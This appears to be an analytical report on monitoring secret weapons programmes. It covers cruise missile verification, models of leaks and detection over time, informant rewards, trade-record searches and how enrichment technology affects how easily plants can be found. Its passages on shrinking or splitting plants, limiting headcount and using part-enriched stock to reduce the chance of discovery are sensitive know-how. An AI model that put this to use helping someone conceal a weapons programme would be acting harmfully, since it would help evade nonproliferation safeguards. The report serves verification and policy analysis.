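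The Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, is narrow enough to fit in a standard torpedo tube. The US Navy planned to buy about 4,000 and to equip some 200 ships and submarines to carry them. More than 80 per cent were to have conventional warheads, and these missiles looked nearly identical to the nuclear ones. Satellites could usually recognise a ballistic missile factory, but cruise missile factories had no distinctive appearance, and storage sites could be even less conspicuous.

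A Tomahawk is clearly a weapon, but outsiders had trouble telling its factories from the ordinary light industry around them and its nuclear version from the conventional one.

The question came up in the negotiations for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991. The Soviet side proposed stationing inspectors at factories and ports. The United States rejected any limit on these missiles in the treaty, arguing that they were not strategic weapons and that limits were "inherently unverifiable".

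OTA's *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992) found no test or facility between production and deployment that a determined cheater could not avoid. Inspections also become more intrusive as the object gets smaller, because a small object could be almost anywhere. OTA concluded that monitoring could not detect secret stockpiles or small secret deployments, but could force a cheater to move the work to clandestine facilities.

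Thomas suspected that American officials worried less about Soviet missiles than about restrictions on their own. She proposed that inspectors tag each permitted missile and check the tags during maintenance, which American missiles underwent every three years. A cheater would then need a second, untagged set of missiles with its own factories and maintenance sites. *Dispelling myths about verification of sea-launched cruise missiles*, an article in *Science*, likewise argued that secret production and deployment would be harder than critics assumed, and described how to verify a total ban.

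The negotiators settled for promises outside the treaty. Each government would announce every year how many long-range nuclear SLCMs it planned to deploy, with a limit of 880. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, the commitment was politically but not legally binding. The limit was higher than any number the United States had or planned, and it did not apply to missiles in storage.

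Two months later, President George H. W. Bush ordered all tactical nuclear weapons, including nuclear Tomahawks, off American surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced a matching withdrawal about a week later. The two leaders achieved more than the negotiators had, but they made no special arrangements to verify the withdrawals.

The earlier Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned similar missiles on land. It covered ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional, along with their launchers. Production of these missiles had no chokepoint either, but OTA found that the total ban made monitoring much easier. Once no permitted missiles of that type remain, any that an observer sees is a violation, so the false-alarm rate in the base-rate calculation falls almost to zero and the number of possible hiding places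 matters much less. However, a ban does not help observers find a missile that never leaves its hiding place.

### Searching with a tip

The calculations so far treat every candidate building as equally suspicious, but observers do not search at random. OTA compared arms control monitoring to assembling a puzzle from many sources, and the National Academies noted that intercepted messages or shipments of special equipment can draw attention to particular facilities.

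Suppose that, in the earlier example with 10,000 candidates, an informant says the plant is in an industrial district containing 50 of them. If the informant is certainly right, the first test will produce an average of about 0.5 false alarms, and an alarm will be right about 65 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent without the tip. If the informant has only an even chance of being right, an alarm will still be right about 48 per cent of the time, the same as in a search of 100 buildings. Finding the second independent sign as well would raise that probability to almost 99 per cent.

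A search can therefore look hopeless in calculations that assume no tip, even when a real search could succeed. How much tips help depends on how many people could provide one. The National Academies thought that even an experienced state would need at least several hundred people to produce weapons in secret, whereas a hidden store needs only a few.

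## Exposure through people, purchases and time

A programme that no sensor can detect still has to employ people, buy equipment and spend time on the work. An employee may talk, or an investigator may notice a suspicious shipping record, and both become more likely the longer the work lasts.

### A small risk every day

The simplest model gives discovery the same small probability, h, on every day that the programme runs. The chance that outsiders have discovered it by day T is then

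P(discovered by T) = 1 − exp(−hT)

The programme's exposure, hT, is the risk accumulated over its whole life. With a daily risk of one in 1,000, the chance of discovery is about 31 per cent after one year, 84 per cent after five and 97 per cent after ten. Halving a small exposure roughly halves the chance of discovery, but halving a large one reduces it by a smaller proportion. For example, cutting exposure from 3 to 1.5 lowers the chance only from 95 to 78 per cent.

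The risk varies from day to day and is probably higher while the owners are still building and buying. The formula still works if the sum of the daily risks replaces hT.

Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programmes, estimated how long Iran would need to make bomb material at secret sites after the strikes of June 2025. It treated the risk of detection as "a function of conspicuousness and time", because on any day an insider might become an informant or a security lapse might reveal the work.

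### Leaks and headcount

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of leaks to test whether popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret. He supposed that each of the N people who know a secret has a small probability p of giving it away in any year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes used this as the yearly rate of leaks, which gives

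P(exposed by year t) = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

When p × N is small, exposure is roughly p × N × t, so 100 people keeping a secret for ten years are about as risky as 1,000 people keeping it for one year.

The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that everyone in the headcount knows the secret, that a single leak by anyone exposes it, and that outsiders never discover it by other means. It also assumes that people leak independently of one another and that each is equally likely to leak in every year.

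Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), involved up to 30,000 people and was exposed after six years. The Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, involved 6,700 people and was exposed after 25 years. Misleading forensic work at the FBI involved 500 people and was exposed after six years. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. This gave leak rates of about 4 in a million per person per year for the first two cases and 245 in a million for the FBI.

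That sixtyfold gap greatly changes how many people could keep a weapons programme secret. Grimes calculated that, at the lowest rate, up to 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with no more than a 5 per cent chance of exposure. At the FBI rate, the same formula gives a limit of 21.

South Africa's secret weapons programme, which built six bombs, reportedly employed 1,000 people in all but never more than 300 at once, according to the National Academies. The formula gives 300 informed people about a 1 per cent chance of a leak over ten years at the lowest rate and about 51 per cent at the highest. For a team of 50, closer to the few dozen technicians in Kemp's modern centrifuge plant, the chances are 0.2 per cent and 11 per cent. In this example, cutting the staff lowers the risk by a factor of four to six, although the risk itself is almost unknown.

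People who leave still know the secret. If all 1,000 South African employees had known it for the full ten years, the two figures would rise to 4 and 89 per cent.

### Criticisms of the leak model

Grimes also modelled secrets whose keepers gradually die, but got the mathematics wrong. A reader of the journal, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that his curves for such groups rose and then fell, which would mean an exposed secret could become secret again. The journal's editor agreed but replied that Grimes's conclusions rested on constant headcounts, for which the formula was right. Grimes (2021) later corrected the method in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* by adding up the risk over time.

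The data are a more serious weakness. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, called the headcounts guesswork. Grimes's figure for PRISM was the NSA's entire workforce, though perhaps only hundreds or tens of people knew. If 300 knew, the leak rate per person would be 100 times higher than Grimes's estimate. Grimes had chosen large headcounts to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

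There is also a bias in the other direction, as Hagen (2022) argued in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, because all three secrets came out and nobody can sample the ones that did not. Suppose that half of all secret programmes have a yearly exposure of 0.5 and the other half only 0.05. After five years, about four-fifths of the exposed programmes would come from the first group, and about nine-tenths of those still hidden would come from the second. Anyone who studied only the exposed programmes would think secrets much harder to keep than they are. Grimes judged that his generous headcounts more than made up for this, but three cases are too few to show whether he was right.

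Hagen also reports an objection by the philosopher M Dentith that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Edward Snowden, for example, discovered an NSA programme he had not designed and objected to it. Hagen answers that all three at least worked for the institutions involved. For a weapons programme, this suggests the headcount should include people who work near the secret, such as drivers and accountants, as well as those officially told about it.

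Managers can reduce the number of people able to expose a secret program by limiting what each worker knows. The National Academies thought this deception would be difficult in a country where everybody knew that the government had to declare all nuclear work and admit inspectors.

A leak does not always lead to exposure. Hagen gives examples of people who confessed to a part in famous assassinations without persuading officials or the press. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. The Soviet Union learned its outlines and many technical details from people connected with it, but the project stayed secret from the public and finished its work. The National Academies expected one defector among hundreds to be enough to expose a modern programme, but they assumed a system where other governments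 could demand an inspection to check the story.

### When a smaller plant is more exposed

A smaller plant usually takes longer to do the same job. The derivation that follows is original and not a published result. Suppose that a plant's output is proportional to its size S, so that a plant half the size takes twice as long to make the same amount. Suppose also that the daily risk of discovery grows with size raised to some power a. Then

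h ∝ S^a and T ∝ 1/S, so exposure hT ∝ S^(a − 1)

Shrinking the plant lowers exposure only if a is greater than 1. If a is less than 1, the extra time adds more exposure than the smaller size removes. The table shows the effect of halving the size of a plant with an exposure of 0.5, which corresponds to a 39 per cent chance of discovery.

| a | Daily risk | Duration | Exposure | Chance of discovery |
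|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | Doubles | Rises by 41% | 51% |
| 1 | Falls by 50% | Doubles | Unchanged | 39% |
| 2 | Falls by 75% | Doubles | Falls by 50% | 22% |

Nobody has measured *a* for a real programme, but the mechanisms described so far suggest some values. If staff numbers fall in proportion to plant size, *a* is about 1 in the leak model, because the job takes the same number of person-years in a small plant as in a large one. If every plant needs a minimum number of managers and guards, *a* is below 1.

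For sensors, a depends on the signature. By Habib's figures, the range at which a sensor could detect the electric field of centrifuge motors grows with the fourth root of the number of machines, so the area within range grows with the square root. If searchers moved sensors around at random, their daily chance of coming within range would be proportional to that area, so a would be 0.5. For heat, a can be well above 1 over the range of sizes where a smaller plant's heat drops below the detection threshold, because the risk of detection from heat then falls much more than in proportion to size.

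A real programme faces all these risks together. As the plant gets smaller, the risks that barely change with size make up more of the total. The first cuts in size may therefore lower exposure, while later cuts may raise it.

The derivation counts only production time, and that can be a small part of the whole. Iran Watch estimated the minimum time to make material for five weapons at plants of different sizes, leaving out the time needed to build the plant and install the machines:

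| Starting material | 3,132 centrifuges | 1,566 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | 15 days | 29 days |
| Uranium enriched up to 5% | 153 days | 305 days |
| Natural uranium | 496 days | 992 days |

Suppose that setting up either plant takes a year, that the daily risk is the same during that year as during production, and that a is 0.5. Starting from natural uranium, the smaller plant would have about 11 per cent more exposure than the larger one. Starting from uranium enriched to 60 per cent, it would have about 27 per cent less, because its two extra weeks of production add little to a year of preparation. Iran's missing stockpile therefore weakens the protection that outsiders get from long production times.

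Better machines also avoid the trade-off. Iran Watch assumes that Iran's IR-2m centrifuge does five times as much enrichment work as the older IR-1, so a plant using IR-2m machines can do the same work in the same time with a fifth as many. This lowers its exposure for any value of a above zero.

### Splitting a programme among several sites

The same condition decides whether splitting a programme lowers the chance that outsiders find some part of it. If the owner divides a plant of size S into n equal sites that run at the same time, the job takes as long as before, and the total daily risk is

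n × (S/n)^a = S^a × n^(1 − a)

up to the same constant as before. With two sites, exposure rises by 41 per cent if a is 0.5 and halves if a is 2, exactly as when one plant shrinks to half its size and runs for twice as long. Either way, the programme has twice as many days of operation at a half-size site.

Iran Watch gives a different reason for splitting a programme. If an enemy found and bombed one site, work could continue at another. If the programme with a 39 per cent chance of discovery is split in two, with a = 0.5, the chance that outsiders find at least one site rises to 51 per cent, but the chance that they find both is only about 9 per cent.

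That second figure assumes that finding one site doesn't help in finding the other. Sites in one programme are likely to share managers, suppliers and deliveries, so an informant or seized accounts could reveal both. In that case, splitting the programme adds places where something can go wrong and gives less protection against losing both sites.

Splitting a programme between two sites also limits what outsiders gain from finding one of them. The discovery proves that the programme exists, which may be enough for a diplomatic response, but it leaves half the capacity running.

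### Purchases and shipping records

Suppliers, banks and customs offices keep records that a programme's owner cannot erase. An investigator can still read an invoice years after a plant has shut down and its heat signal has disappeared.

Halving the size of an enrichment plant roughly halves the number of machines its owner must buy, because the owner buys each machine only once, even though the plant will run for twice as long. But a smaller plant needs just as much raw material. By Iran Watch's estimates, making enough enriched uranium for five weapons takes about 22.4 tonnes of natural uranium whether the plant has 3,132 centrifuges or 1,044. The National Academies noted that states might detect attempts to import uranium secretly. A state that already has a stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, however, would need only 167 kg of it for the same five weapons.

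Analysts can now search trade records on a large scale. *Signals in the Noise*, published by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes NTI's two-year project with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), which investigates illicit networks. In one test, software searched more than four million records and produced 50 new leads. Of the entities that the two groups identified, the US government added at least ten to an export control list during the project.

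The software can point to real offenders. NTI also suggested that evading detection may one day be impossible, but the project's results do not support this because nobody knows how many illicit buyers the search missed.

Smuggling can be easier to detect when the flow is large, as the trade in AI chips illustrates. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, although customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons.

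C4ADS (2026) used individual records to trace 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in all. That is less than half of one per cent of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian totals, too small to find by comparing national figures. C4ADS found the shipments because the documents mentioned the chips, and it said its count almost certainly understated the trade.

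Estimates of how much smuggling goes undetected rely on judgement. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about 25 per cent of diverted chips, with a plausible range from 10 to 80 per cent. It based the central figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its reason for not using a lower figure was that investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier deals, which applies to weapons purchases too. Each new order through the same middleman therefore raises the risk that past orders will be discovered.

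### Paying people to talk

The National Academies called human sources the surest way to find a hidden store of weapons, and expected them to be even more valuable for detecting secret production. Governments can try to make insiders more willing to come forward. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* quotes the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if the costs of defecting are low and the rewards are high.

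The US offer in November 2026 of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program raises the reward for informing, and possible relocation lowers the risk. The offer covers facilities, equipment, scientific staff and the movement of any of these, according to Hindustan Times' *US offers reward up to $20 million for Iran's nuclear program information*, so a lorry driver could qualify as well as a physicist. Khaama Press' *US Offers $20 Million Reward for Information on Iran's Nuclear* noted that the announcement did not specify what would earn the full sum.

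In the leak model, a reward raises p, the chance that any one person talks. When the overall chance of a leak is small, doubling p has the same effect as doubling the number of people who know. If a programme shrinks from 300 informed people to 50, a reward would have to make each person about six times as likely to talk in order to restore the original risk.

There is little evidence that public reward offers work. The US State Department's *Reward offer for information on the financial mechanisms*, a notice about Iran's Revolutionary Guard, reports that the same reward programme has paid more than $150 million to more than 100 people since 1984. That averages roughly $1.5 million each, far below the reward offered in the Iran notice. The payments were for help in catching terrorists or preventing attacks, and the notice does not indicate how many recipients would have come forward without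 money or how many other tips were false.

Iran Watch concluded from the June 2025 strikes that Israeli intelligence had thoroughly penetrated Iran's nuclear programme. The strikes came more than a year before the $20 million offer. They are good evidence that a determined intelligence service can get inside a secret programme, but not that a public advertisement would.

Rewards can also cause trouble for inspectors. Iran called the offer "appalling" and suggested that it could lead IAEA staff to gather intelligence for Washington, The Business Times reported. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, replied that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. The offer gave Tehran another argument for continuing to shut out inspectors, though it did not cause the shutout.

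Legal protection is another way to encourage informants. Under a proposal known as societal verification, which the National Academies discussed, states would make it a crime to take part in banned weapons work, require citizens to report such work to an international commission, and guarantee immunity to anyone who reports it. A government planning to cheat could screen its staff but never be certain that all of them would stay loyal. The scheme depends on governments passing and honouring such laws, so it would probably be weakest in the states that worry other countries most.

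Any offer of money also attracts false tips, which can hide a true one just as lookalike buildings can hide a real site. AI may make this problem worse. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will flood the world with disinformation, but concludes that this will make human sources more important. A tip is most useful when it includes details that analysts can check without entering the building, such as a supplier's name or a delivery date.

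## How uranium enrichment plants shrank

The number of people a secret programme employs, what it buys and how long it runs all depend on its technology. Uranium enrichment is a clear example. Engineers have replaced one enrichment method with another that needs far less space and electricity, and a company in Kentucky now has a licence to build the first commercial plant that uses a third method.

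### Measuring the work of enrichment

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same chemically but is slightly heavier. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon-grade uranium typically contains 90 per cent. An enrichment plant takes in uranium hexafluoride, a uranium compound that turns to gas when warmed, and divides it into a small stream with more uranium-235 and a large waste stream with less, called the tails.

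The separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort needed to enrich uranium. The number of SWUs rises with the quantity of uranium and with the difference in uranium-235 concentration between the enriched and depleted streams. It does not depend on the type of machine, so analysts can use it to compare different kinds of plants.

By Habib's figures, fuelling a large power reactor takes about 110,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, while 1,000 centrifuges doing about 5,000 SWU a year could make 25 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium, enough for one weapon. The enrichment work needed to fuel one reactor for a year would therefore be enough for more than 20 weapons. Published estimates for a single weapon range from about 3,500 to 9,000 SWU because analysts assume different amounts of uranium in each weapon and of uranium-235 left in the tails.

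A weapons plant can be tiny by the industry's standards, whatever enrichment method it uses. Snyder (2021), in *Proliferation Risks of Laser Enrichment of Uranium*, put the capacity of Urenco, a European enrichment company, at 19 million SWU a year, nearly 4,000 times the capacity needed to make enough for one weapon a year.

### Gaseous diffusion

The wartime K-25 plant at Oak Ridge pumped uranium hexafluoride gas against porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so they pass through a little more readily. Each barrier enriched the gas so little that it had to go through about 3,000 stages, according to the Nuclear Museum. The museum puts the plant's cost at $512 million, or $6.5 billion in 2010 dollars.

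All that pumping took a great deal of electricity. By 1945, Kemp wrote, K-25 consumed nearly three times as much as Detroit, then a city full of heavy industry. Its power station became the largest steam electric plant in the world, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Builders moved almost 3 million cubic yards of earth for the main buildings alone, according to a history held by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. The construction site, power station, waste heat and influx of workers would each have been enough for a modern observer to detect the plant.

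Comparing K-25 with a small centrifuge plant exaggerates how much the technology itself has shrunk, because K-25 supplied a wartime bomb programme and the centrifuge plant in Kemp's comparison makes enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. Energy per SWU is a fairer measure. The usual figure for gaseous diffusion is about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Habib's centrifuges each use 200 watts and produce 5 SWU a year, which works out to about 350 kilowatt-hours per SWU, and Snyder gives 50 for Urenco's.

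At those rates, a plant doing 5,000 SWU a year would draw about 1.4 megawatts continuously with diffusion, 200 kilowatts with the older centrifuges and 30 kilowatts with Urenco's. Moving from diffusion to the older centrifuges cuts power use about sevenfold, a large saving but far smaller than the gap between Detroit's power use and a diesel generator's output. The real saving is probably more than sevenfold, since a diffusion plant that small would be unlikely to match the efficiency of a large one.

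### Centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins a tall, narrow cylinder, called the rotor, very fast inside a vacuum casing. The heavier gas molecules drift towards the wall, and the machine draws off the gas nearer the centre, which has slightly more uranium-235. The rotor meets little friction, so it needs little power to keep spinning.

Kemp's plant for one bomb a year might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Habib gives an area of 500 square metres for a plant of about the same capacity, but it would need twice that if each machine took up one square metre, as Iran Watch assumes from Iran's plant at Natanz. The table compares these figures with those for K-25 and for a laser plant that Snyder modelled, which is discussed below.

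| | Gaseous diffusion (K-25) | Centrifuges, one weapon a year | Lasers, one weapon a year (model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 12,000 at peak | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians | Unknown |
| Floor area | About 178,000 m² | 500 to 1,000 m² | About 300 m² |
| Power | Nearly three times Detroit's in 1945 | About 200 kW | About 10 kW or less |
| Cost | $512 million in 1940s money | As little as $20 million | Unknown |

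The staffing figure covers only the plant. A whole secret weapons programme would need several hundred people or more. The $20 million is the low end of a range and excludes what a state spends on failed designs before it has a working machine.

Centrifuges now do far more enrichment work per machine. In Habib's comparison, Pakistan's first model does 1 to 3 SWU a year, its second does 5, Urenco's does 40 and an American model, twelve metres long, does 300. A plant doing 5,000 SWU a year would need 1,000 of Pakistan's second model or 125 of Urenco's. Few states could build the best machines, though, and Kemp's argument does not depend on them.

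Kemp was writing about the basic centrifuge of the 1960s, which he thought nearly all states could build without foreign help or materials that other governments could withhold. His evidence included the histories of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British government studies. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", and that access to the technology had stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. He concluded that governments should pay more attention to why states want weapons.

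Those histories are good evidence that many countries can build centrifuge plants, but hiding one is a separate problem. To argue that it can be done, Kemp relied on properties of the machines that he had described in an earlier paper, *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (Kemp 2008). He explained there that a centrifuge plant looks like any other industrial building from overhead and leaks very little. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so a crack lets air in instead of letting gas out. He knew of no published method for detecting or identifying such a plant from more than a few kilometres away.

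The few kilometres in that estimate match Habib's ranges for the magnetic field of unshielded motors. Satellite photographs help once somebody knows where to look. Habib noted that images with one-metre resolution show the production areas at Pakistan's Kahuta plant well enough for analysts to estimate its scale.

The move from diffusion to centrifuges removed the heat, the power station, the enormous building and most of the workforce, and left almost no chemical trace. Some signs remain, because a state still has to buy or make the machines and supply any enrichment plant with uranium hexafluoride. *Uranium Signatures* lists foreign orders for special high-strength metals and large vacuum systems among the clues to a country's intentions. A new uranium mine may be an early hint of a weapons programme, but it fits a civilian programme equally well.

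### Looking for the gas supply

In a 2008 paper, Kemp proposed searching for secret enrichment plants' supply of uranium hexafluoride gas. The IAEA can already monitor known conversion plants, which make the gas. If inspectors could be sure that none of these plants' output was being diverted, a secret enrichment plant would have to get its gas on the black market or from a secret conversion plant. Finding a secret conversion plant would then strongly suggest that there was a secret enrichment plant too.

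Conversion plants leak more than centrifuge plants because their pipes run above atmospheric pressure. The escaping gas reacts with moisture to form uranyl fluoride, a dust that Kemp later wanted to detect with cheap sensors. He expected the worldwide background of uranyl fluoride to be close to zero. Testing for uranium alone would not work, because ordinary rock contains it and wind carries rock dust everywhere.

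Kemp then estimated how far away an air sampler might detect an imaginary conversion plant that supplied enough gas for one weapon a year. He assumed it would leak at the same rate as an American plant of the 1960s, which lost about 0.24 grams of uranium for every kilogram it processed. That came to roughly 10 grams of gas a day. He fed this figure into a weather model, using real wind records from January 2003 and a release point in central Texas, and mapped where the dust would go.

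At 200 to 300 km from the plant, the concentration of uranyl fluoride would be about a ten-millionth of a microgram per cubic metre of air. City air carries about 100 micrograms of dust per cubic metre, so uranyl fluoride would make up roughly one part in a billion of the dust on a filter. Laboratories can detect other substances at that level, but Kemp could not identify a method that would certainly work for uranyl fluoride. Desert air can hold ten times as much dust, which would dilute the sample further.

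If a method did work at 200 km, it would need far fewer sensors than magnetic detection, which would take more than 100,000 to search a country the size of Iran. A circle with a radius of 200 km covers about 125,000 square kilometres, and thirteen such circles would equal Iran's area. The number of sensors needed would be several times higher than thirteen because a plume reaches only places downwind, but it might still be in the dozens.

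An accident would be much easier to detect. Kemp modelled a spill of 200 kg of gas and found concentrations about ten thousand times higher at distances of 400 to 800 km. At one American plant, workers filled about 11,600 cylinders and only one released its entire contents. A plant supplying one weapon a year would fill about one cylinder a year, so at that rate it would have a similar accident about once in 10,000 years. But most American facilities have had some kind of cylinder accident, which suggests that inexperienced staff might have one early on. Kemp concluded that nobody could get a realistic probability of such a spill from the data.

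He acknowledged that the scheme assumed that the leak rate from a single old plant would hold elsewhere, that other conversion plants in the region would not produce a confusing background, and that somebody would develop a sensitive enough test.

Eight years later the outlook had not improved much. Kemp (2016) reviewed the whole field in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* and reported that nobody had deployed a robust detection system. He attributed this to high costs, the limits of detectors, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about signal strength. He thought more research could help, but because of the countermeasures he expected long-term verification of nuclear agreements to depend on other methods.

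Habib also noted that sampling air, soil and water over a wide area becomes much more expensive as the area grows, so most proposals cover selected parts of a region and leave gaps between them.

Kemp still thought that sensors were worth pursuing. In his 2018 interview with MIT News, he described a sealed, solar-powered box, something like a small weather station, in which a fan blows air over a sensor designed to detect the bond between uranium and fluorine. He presented this as an addition to traditional intelligence, which can be unreliable in closed societies such as North Korea. A sensor network could catch a careless programme, or force a careful one to spend more time and money, even if a determined state could eventually defeat it.

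### The dispute over lasers

Diffusion and centrifuges exploit the small difference in weight between the two kinds of uranium, while laser enrichment exploits a difference in the light they absorb. Operators tune a laser to a wavelength that excites only the molecules containing uranium-235, then separate the excited molecules from the rest. Researchers spent about forty years on two earlier versions and abandoned both because of their cost. The Australian company Silex Systems developed the current version, SILEX, and licensed it to Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) in the United States.

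In 2010, the physicist Francis Slakey and the economist Linda Cohen argued in *Nature* that the proliferation risks of laser enrichment outweighed its benefits. That year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American plants, received a petition to assess proliferation risk as part of licensing. Nineteen nuclear experts made a similar request in 2012. The same year, the commission licensed GLE to build a plant in Wilmington, North Carolina.

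General Electric and Hitachi, then the main owners of GLE, had commissioned the only assessment of the technology and never published it. *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology* (Snyder, 2016) summarises its reported conclusions. These were that a SILEX plant would be smaller and use less power than a comparable centrifuge plant, but would be easier to detect, mainly because suppliers and governments would notice purchases of laser equipment, and that the technology would be beyond the abilities of most states that might want a bomb.

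Snyder doubted both reassuring conclusions. Lasers have many commercial and scientific uses, so an order for one may not look suspicious, and it was unclear whether the companies had considered every type of laser that could enrich uranium. It was also unclear whether they had judged correctly which states could master the technology. In his 2021 slides he added that researchers were studying the same physics as a way to make boron for cancer treatment, so expertise may spread through work unrelated to uranium.

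Because the real design is secret, he also built his own model. In it, a laser plant producing 32.5 kg of 90 per cent uranium a year, a little more than the IAEA's measure of one weapon's worth, would fit in a space of 20 by 15 metres. The plant would do about 9,000 SWU a year and use less than 10 kilowatt-hours for each, a constant draw of about 10 kilowatts.

How much smaller the laser plant is than a centrifuge plant depends on the centrifuge. A plant with the Pakistani machines in Habib's study would need 1,800 of them, about 900 square metres and 360 kilowatts to do the same 9,000 SWU. The laser plant would take up a third of that space and use about a thirty-fifth of the power. A plant with Urenco's machines would need only 225, which at one square metre each would take up less floor space than Snyder's lasers but use about five times as much power. Snyder seems to have had this in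 mind, because he wrote in his slides that lasers need less space than most centrifuge designs and added "URENCO?" in brackets.

A state starting a secret programme is more likely to have machines like Pakistan's, so the larger saving is probably the relevant one. But Snyder calculated his figures for an ideal plant, and in 2021 he called the paper "fairly limited". He thought the hardest steps would probably be extracting the enriched product and handling the gas between stages, which would take equipment and space in a real plant. On the other hand, he assumed that the separation at each stage was near the bottom of the range that Silex claims, and better separation would shrink the plant further.

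Some later accounts overstate how much smaller laser plants are than centrifuge plants. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* notes that a laser plant making one weapon's worth of enriched uranium a year could be smaller than a basketball court, and far easier to hide in a warehouse than a commercial centrifuge plant covering tens of thousands of square metres. But a centrifuge plant with the same output as the laser plant would fill only one to two and a half basketball courts, and would also fit in a warehouse.

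NTI's other points are stronger. Lower electricity use removes one more clue, and a process with fewer stages might produce weapon-grade material sooner, which would leave less time for anyone to discover it.

The step from centrifuges to lasers probably matters much less for detection than the step from diffusion to centrifuges. A plant that draws 200 kilowatts is already hard to tell apart from ordinary factories, and cutting its draw to 10 kilowatts does not make it much harder. Lasers would make a difference if they brought enrichment within reach of states that could not build centrifuges, but Kemp's history suggests that few such states are left. A state that can build centrifuges has little reason to prefer laser enrichment, which no one has yet run at commercial scale.

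The one publicly known project has moved slowly. GLE never built the Wilmington plant. It turned instead to Paducah, Kentucky, where it plans to re-enrich the US government's 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium left over from an old diffusion plant. On 30 November 2026, the NRC issued a licence for the site after a 16-month review. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026), GLE may install up to 6 million SWU a year and enrich uranium to as much as 8 per cent, but has not yet made a final investment decision.

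The Paducah plant will be large. WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026) puts its cost at $1.76 billion and reports that GLE has begun to clear the site, plans to start construction in 2027 and hopes to be producing by 2030. An earlier report, WKMS's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff recommend license for Global Laser Enrichment’s Paducah site* (2026), puts the land at 665 acres. The plant's licensed capacity is more than 600 times that of Snyder's model, so its size is little guide to how small a secret plant could be.

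Snyder warned in 2021 against judging the risk by whether GLE succeeds. If the company fails, the reason may be the price of enriched uranium, which would hardly matter to a government that wants a bomb. If it succeeds, more countries may take an interest in the technology, and trained people and equipment will move through more channels that are hard to watch. Drawing on Snyder's paper, the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2016) called for a formal public assessment by people with access to the real design. Without one, outsiders must rely on a model and a summary of a private report.

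### How a stock of part-enriched uranium shrinks the work

By starting with partly enriched uranium, a state can also shrink its secret plant without improving its machines, because most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning.

About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. To reach 5 per cent, a plant has to remove 860 of the other atoms, leaving 140. At 60 per cent about 12 atoms remain, and at 90 per cent about eight. The plant has then removed about 992 atoms, only four of them between 60 and 90 per cent. This count ignores the uranium-235 that ends up in the tails. The SWU is a more complicated measure than a count of atoms, but it follows the same pattern.

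Iran Watch calculated the work needed for five weapons, using 20 kg of 90 per cent uranium for each:

| Starting material | Work for five weapons (SWU) | Share of the work from natural uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 19,464 | 100% |
| Uranium enriched up to 5% | 5,987 | 31% |
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | 561 | 3% |

Enriching uranium to 5 per cent, an ordinary level for reactor fuel, takes more than two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade. From 60 per cent, the remaining work is about one thirty-fifth of the work needed from natural uranium. Iran Watch assumed that material described as "up to" 60 per cent was 54 per cent, which slightly raises its estimate of the remaining work.

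A programme can use this saving to shorten the run, shrink the plant or do some of each, so the trade-off between size and time mostly disappears. The larger plant that Iran Watch considers, with 3,132 centrifuges, is roughly the size of Iran's site at Fordow and would take 496 days starting from natural uranium. At one square metre per machine, it would occupy about 3,100 square metres. A plant a thirty-fifth of that size, about 90 square metres, could do the remaining work from 60 per cent material in the same time. A real plant could not be scaled down so neatly, so the comparison is only approximate.

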